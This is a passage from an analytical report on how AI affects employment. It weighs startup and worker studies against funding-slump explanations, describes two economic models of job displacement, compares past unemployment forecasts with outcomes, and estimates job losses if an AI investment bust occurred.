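The startup studies only partly separate AI's effect from the fall in venture funding. Gupta and colleagues compare startups within the same industry and state, which removes any shock that affected, for example, all financial software startups equally. Their estimate also barely changes when they exclude every startup that had raised venture capital before ChatGPT. If the funding slump had caused the job losses, startups without venture capital should have been much less affected.

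That test is weaker than it seems. A startup without venture capital may have been counting on raising its first round, or relying on wealthy individuals who also became more cautious. Its customers may have been venture-backed companies that were cutting their budgets. A startup short of cash would probably cut junior staff first with or without AI, so the shift towards senior staff doesn't show that AI was the cause.

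The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed and less exposed startups kept pace with each other until ChatGPT's release, even though funding was already falling during 2022. But startups that had raised money in 2021 were still spending it in 2022, and would have felt the slump in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

The best evidence against the funding explanation is that exposed startups went on to raise more money than others. If investors had turned against them, they should have raised less. But investors in 2023 wanted startups to spend less, so those that cut staff early may have attracted more money for that reason alone. Gupta and colleagues know when each startup last raised money, so they could test the funding explanation more directly by comparing exposed startups that closed a round just before the slump with equally exposed ones that were about to run out of money. If both groups lost staff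 at the same rate, funding was not the cause.

Even if the estimates are right, AI explains only part of the fall in startup team sizes. The average seed-stage team on Carta shrank by 40%. Gupta and colleagues found that new startups became 7% smaller, which would account for about a sixth of that fall, while Bena and colleagues' estimate of 25% would account for more than half. These estimates are too far apart to show whether AI or other causes contributed more. Neither includes any effect AI had on less exposed startups.

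Funding is a weaker explanation for the worker evidence. Most employees in the ADP sample work at established firms that do not depend on venture capital. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. They also compare these workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of a firm losing its funding. Those estimates point in the same direction but are more sensitive to choices about the data.

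Changes in AI after 2022 offer a cleaner comparison because the funding slump was over by then. Borri and colleagues compared listed companies' job advertisements before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code, its AI programming agent. Agents' share of the AI use the researchers track rose from under 9% that month to 77% a year later.

Before the release, companies whose share prices moved closely with the use of AI agents advertised jobs at about the same pace as others. Over the next six months, each standard deviation of this exposure to agents was associated with 4.7% slower growth in job advertisements. The slowdown was about 4.5% for non-senior jobs and not statistically significant for senior ones. The venture slump of 2022 can't easily explain a gap that opened among listed companies three years later. But share prices also reflect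 everything else investors know about a company, so some exposed companies may have been heading for a hiring slowdown for other reasons.

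## Models and forecasts: how predictable the employment effect is

Records of firms and workers show roughly what AI has done to employment so far. A forecast also needs a theory of how fast old work disappears and how fast new work replaces it. If both happen at the same speed, total employment barely changes. If the old work disappears first, employment dips, and how far it dips depends on how long the new work takes to arrive.

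### Quick savings and slow hiring

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, built a model around that delay. In it, AI makes existing products cheaper to produce and new products easier to start. A software company with a help desk can use AI to answer customers as soon as the tool works, because it already has customers. Someone who uses AI to write a new program still has to find buyers and make the program reliable, and may hire nobody until then. Both economists work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, so they have some stake in the view that AI creates work.

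Each unit of a product takes many small tasks. A person needs one hour for a task, while AI needs some computing power plus 12 minutes of human checking. Firms use whichever is cheaper. At the start, AI does 20% of the tasks, so a unit takes 0.84 hours of human work. When AI becomes more efficient, firms hand over more tasks, and paid hours recover to their old level once:

ℓ(Q − Q₀) + f(M − M₀) + (hP − h₀P₀) ≥ Q₀(ℓ₀ − ℓ)

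The right-hand side is the work AI saves on the original output, where Q is output, ℓ is human hours per unit, and a subscript zero marks the value before AI improved. The left-hand side is the new paid work from selling more units, maintaining more products (M products at f hours each) and developing unfinished ones (P projects at h hours each). It excludes founders' unpaid time.

For example, suppose firms make 1,000 units and AI's share of tasks rises from 20% to 25%. Human work falls from 840 hours to 800. To make up the lost 40 hours, firms could sell 50 more units, since each now takes 0.8 hours. Or they could sell only 25 more and spend the other 20 hours on new products.

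In the main version of the model, sales of existing products take about three and a half years to rise halfway to their new level. Esposito and Zhang then simulated a 50% gain in AI's efficiency together with a 25% cut in the basic effort needed to start a project. The table shows how the result depends on how quickly the efficiency gain reaches firms.

| Time for the gain to arrive | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
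|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.58% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 |

The US has nearly 160 million payroll jobs. If jobs fell in line with hours, a sudden productivity gain would eliminate about seven million of them, while the same gain spread over seven years would eliminate about 370,000 at the worst point. Almost all of the loss from the sudden gain occurs because firms need time to find more customers. When Esposito and Zhang let sales of existing products expand instantly, a sudden gain cut hours by only 0.07%.

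After 15 years, hours are 0.3% higher than they would have been without the gain, and people consume 6.6% more. This result depends on what people do with their higher incomes. If they use more of the money to work less, hours are still 0.5% lower after 15 years, and consumption is 5.5% higher.

The model may be too optimistic for three reasons. First, it assumes a single 50% gain, whereas AI has kept improving, and a new gain could start another dip before the last one ends. Second, wages adjust freely, so people who work less do so by choice and nobody is unemployed. In the sudden case, real wages fall by 9% at first. Third, the model has no venture investors who could refuse to fund a good project. Many startups outside AI have struggled to raise money since 2021, and if they can't, the hiring on the left-hand side of the condition would come later or not at all.

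Esposito and Zhang base their sequence on the computing era. Between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million American jobs a year, while older firms lost a net average of almost one million. But a firm in its first year has no jobs to lose, so the same pattern could appear without computers. Comparing industries is a better test, and those more exposed to automation had lost significantly more jobs at established firms by 1982. The estimated gains at newer firms were largest towards the end of the period, but they are too uncertain to be good evidence that new firms offset these losses.

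### What 72 industries show

Esposito and Zhang also looked for both effects of AI in job records from 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026. They measured each industry's exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. The table gives changes as a percentage of each industry's 2019 employment. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error, and an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to be convincing.

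| | Average industry | Difference for an industry one standard deviation more exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly opened workplaces | +16.2 | +0.24 | 1.91 |
| Existing workplaces, including closures | −13.6 | −1.09 | 1.85 |
| Total | +2.6 | −0.85 | 0.98 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero. One rougher comparison did find that total job growth was about 10 points lower in industries where AI is most helpful to people starting a firm than in those where it helps least. But that comparison sets retail and information against health care and construction, and these industries have been growing at different rates for other reasons.

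The results count against a sudden effect, because a 4.6% fall in hours would have been obvious in national payrolls. They can't distinguish a slow effect from no effect, because the slow version of the model predicts a national dip of only 0.23%, while the estimate for total employment ranges from a loss of about 2.8% to a gain of about 1.1% for each standard deviation of exposure.

If the seven-year path began with ChatGPT's release, the low point would fall around September 2026 and hours would recover in late 2029. A shortfall of 370,000 jobs by the low point would average about 8,000 a month, not far below Goldman Sachs's estimates of 11,000 to 16,000. That is too small to detect in the monthly payroll survey, which has a margin of error of about 122,000. Esposito and Zhang expect the loss to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, where ADP payroll records show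 a gap.

Payroll data may also miss some of the new work. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private employers added 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and nobody knows how many exist because of AI. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if official records picked up new work one to three years late, a true dip of 0.23% would look like one of 0.6% to 1.0%.

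### AI as a rival job applicant

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reached a much more pessimistic result with a simulated labour market of 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Each costs 70% of a human wage and applies to five firms per period, while people find openings slowly. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job. They also dismiss a person when switching to AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs.

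AI's arrival raised unemployment by an average of 4.1 percentage points over 30 simulation runs. Twelve fewer people had jobs, about seven because of layoffs and five because of reduced hiring. Most of the people laid off found work again, but they competed with AI applicants for openings that others could have filled.

The result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall, which economists call the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

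| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

AI did about a third of the work in every case. When demand was elastic, firms added enough positions to keep nearly everyone employed. Cheap AI displaced fewer people than expensive AI because the savings let firms expand. When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, because firms had no savings to expand with and still filled many openings with AI.

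Fofanah calls the parameters stylised and says they don't quantify real markets. The simulated market has about 28% unemployment even without AI, because it starts with only 200 positions for 300 people. Wages never change, and nobody can start a new firm.

Esposito and Zhang's model lets wages adjust and new products appear but has no unemployment, while Fofanah's has unemployment but no new firms or wage changes. In both, the employment effect depends on how much more firms sell as costs fall, which a forecaster would need to know for each industry. Recent job growth at law firms and consultancies, and job losses at call centres, suggest that this sales response varies a lot between industries.

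### Forecasts compared with what happened

Several people and organisations have made forecasts specific enough to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known one in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagreed with him a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). In March, Goldman Sachs published a forecast for 2026. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares what executives expected in 2025 with what they reported a year later.

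| Who and when | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| Executives, mid-2025 | 32% expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year | 14% reported a reduction |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2026 | Unemployment rising from 4.3% to 4.5% during 2026 | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | Unemployment not noticeably higher in a year because of AI | Down from 4.2% in June to 4.0% |

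Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026, and a 10% rate would mean about 17 million. Unemployment has risen that fast before, from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Amodei also predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The 19% gap in the ADP records for young workers in exposed jobs is in the predicted direction but much smaller than half.

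His position has also changed several times, which makes its accuracy hard to judge. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he said lasting job losses might be inherent to the technology.

Forecasters can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge its effect on jobs. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have AI that year that could work like a mid-level engineer. Axios reported that he and others expected mid-level coders to become unnecessary soon, and that Meta shortly afterwards announced plans to shrink its workforce by 5%. AI agents did become very good at programming, but Meta still employed more people at the end of 2025 than two years earlier. In *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI's effects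 on work are hard to predict, Lee explains that firms' use of AI depends on costs, management and how well its output fits the rest of their work, as well as on what it can do.

The share of McKinsey respondents who reported job cuts from AI in 2026 was less than half the share who had expected them in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If the ratio stays the same, about 17% will report them. However, the 2025 and 2026 respondents may not be the same people, and a company that stops replacing people who leave may not count this as a cut caused by AI.

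McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. This is good evidence against mass layoffs but weak evidence about graduates, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. McCrory's forecast is also among the easiest to get right, because unemployment usually changes little in a year.

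Low unemployment can also hide a weak job market. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that the government removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures. The unemployment rate stayed low partly because fewer people were working or looking for work. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of adults in the labour force at 61.8%, down from 62.6% in 2025, a difference of about 2.2 million people. Some of those people retired, and lower immigration may have played a part, so AI need not be the reason. The gap of 96,000 jobs between the economists' forecast and the reported figure was within the survey's margin of error.

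### Why ten-year forecasts depend on speed

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of American workers over about ten years and to raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. Those figures imply that about 0.65% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take roughly 11 months to find another. If the same number lost their jobs over three years and searched for just as long, unemployment would rise by about two points. They would probably search for longer, because more people would be competing for the same openings.

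By July 2026 Goldman's estimate of displaced workers had reached 15 million, or about 9% of payroll jobs, according to the Miami Herald. If this measures the same thing as the earlier estimate, Goldman raised its figure by around half in four months. The bank's Joseph Briggs points out that the US economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Absorbing 1.5 million displaced workers a year would take only 5% more job creation, but the new jobs would have to suit former office workers.

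The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent in each group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030, the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, as it would anyway in an ageing population.

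The forecasts behind those averages vary widely. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* lists forecasts of the same share for 2050. The median was 59.2% if AI progresses slowly and 55.0% if it progresses rapidly, a difference of about four points. Within the rapid scenario, the forecasts ran from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61.0% at the 90th, a difference of more than 15 points. Learning how fast AI will improve would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement, most of which is about how the economy will respond.

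Other surveys found similar uncertainty. More than 100 American economists largely agreed about near-term unemployment and job advertisements but disagreed widely about AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Weldon's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* summarizes the views of a panel of leading economists, including Larry Samuelson of Yale, who wrote that AI creates "a great deal of uncertainty, in many areas". Goldman Sachs has noted that predictions of technology reducing the need for workers have "a long history but a poor track record", according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. That record is a reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment, but it covers technologies that could do far fewer kinds of work than AI.

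### How the funding pattern makes prediction harder

A forecast of total investment is usually more accurate than a forecast for one company, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but less error cancels when a few companies do most of the spending. Suppose 1,000 companies each plan to invest $725 million, for a total of $725 billion, and each typically misses its plan by 30%, independently of the others. The total would typically miss by about 1% (30% ÷ √1,000). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. If their plans were equal in size and also typically missed by 30%, independently of each other, the total would typically miss by 15% (30% ÷ √4), or about $109 billion.

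Spending $109 billion on American data centres would support roughly 50,000 to 100,000 job-years, at an estimated one job-year for every $1.1 million to $2.1 million. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the four companies compete for the same customers and could all change their plans at once.

AI spending and interest rates also affect jobs at the same time. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak figures to high interest rates and inflation. If AI spending has helped to push up long-term rates, as many economists think, it has indirectly caused some of the job losses from high rates. These losses are hard to trace to AI because a housebuilder who stops hiring, for example, would give expensive mortgages as the reason.

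Lee points out that labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI, so a link between AI spending and employment doesn't show which caused the other. Trade and immigration policy also make AI's effect on jobs harder to isolate. Briggs attributed the slowdown in job growth in late 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration.

### If the AI boom ends

A collapse in AI investment would cut jobs even if AI replaced no more workers. Wang and Chen see "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think the risk is greatest among highly valued private AI developers, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits. Nvidia, by contrast, had $81.6 billion of revenue in one quarter. Wang and Chen also cite research showing that when an industry's share prices rise sharply, a crash becomes more likely but average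 returns aren't necessarily lower, so investors can't reliably tell in advance which booms will end badly.

The collapse of the dot-com boom is the closest precedent. Investors put roughly $105 billion into American startups in 2000 and about $20 billion in 2003. The table shows annual average employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in millions.

| Industry | 2000 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
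| Information | 3.63 | 3.19 | −12% |
| Computer systems design | 1.25 | 1.12 | −11% |
| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 1.82 | 1.36 | −26% |
| All payroll jobs | 132.0 | 130.3 | −1.3% |

The three technology industries lost about one million jobs, almost a sixth of their total. National unemployment rose from 3.9% in late 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. The technology bust was only one cause of the rise. The September 11 attacks also hurt travel and other industries, and factories were losing work to foreign competitors.

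If the same three industries lost the same percentages of their jobs today, they would lose about 850,000 jobs. Adding Goldman's figure of 319,000 construction jobs linked to data centres brings the total to about 1.2 million, or 0.7% of the labour force. That is slightly more than the rise in unemployment that Goldman expects from a decade of automation, and the losses could happen within two or three years.

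This estimate is probably too high for software and the rest of the information sector. The sector's employment grew by more than a quarter between 1995 and 2000, so companies had many recent hires to let go. This time it has already shrunk by 12% since 2022, while AI money has gone mostly into chips and buildings. Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, so factories in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than American ones. But the estimate leaves out the jobs that would be lost if falling share prices reduced household spending, and those losses could be larger than the ones in the technology industries.

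Economists could probably recognise a bust because programmers and electricians would lose jobs at the same time. If AI is instead replacing office workers while investment continues, programmers lose jobs as electricians gain them. The timing would be harder to predict, because AI developers have large cash reserves and long contracts for computing, which could keep builders busy for a year or more after investors lose interest.

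A bust would not necessarily stop automation. In Esposito and Zhang's model, firms give more tasks to AI when computing gets cheaper. After 2001, companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and their cable made internet access cheap. A glut of data centres could lower the price of AI in the same way, so employers might automate faster while construction workers and startup employees were losing their jobs.
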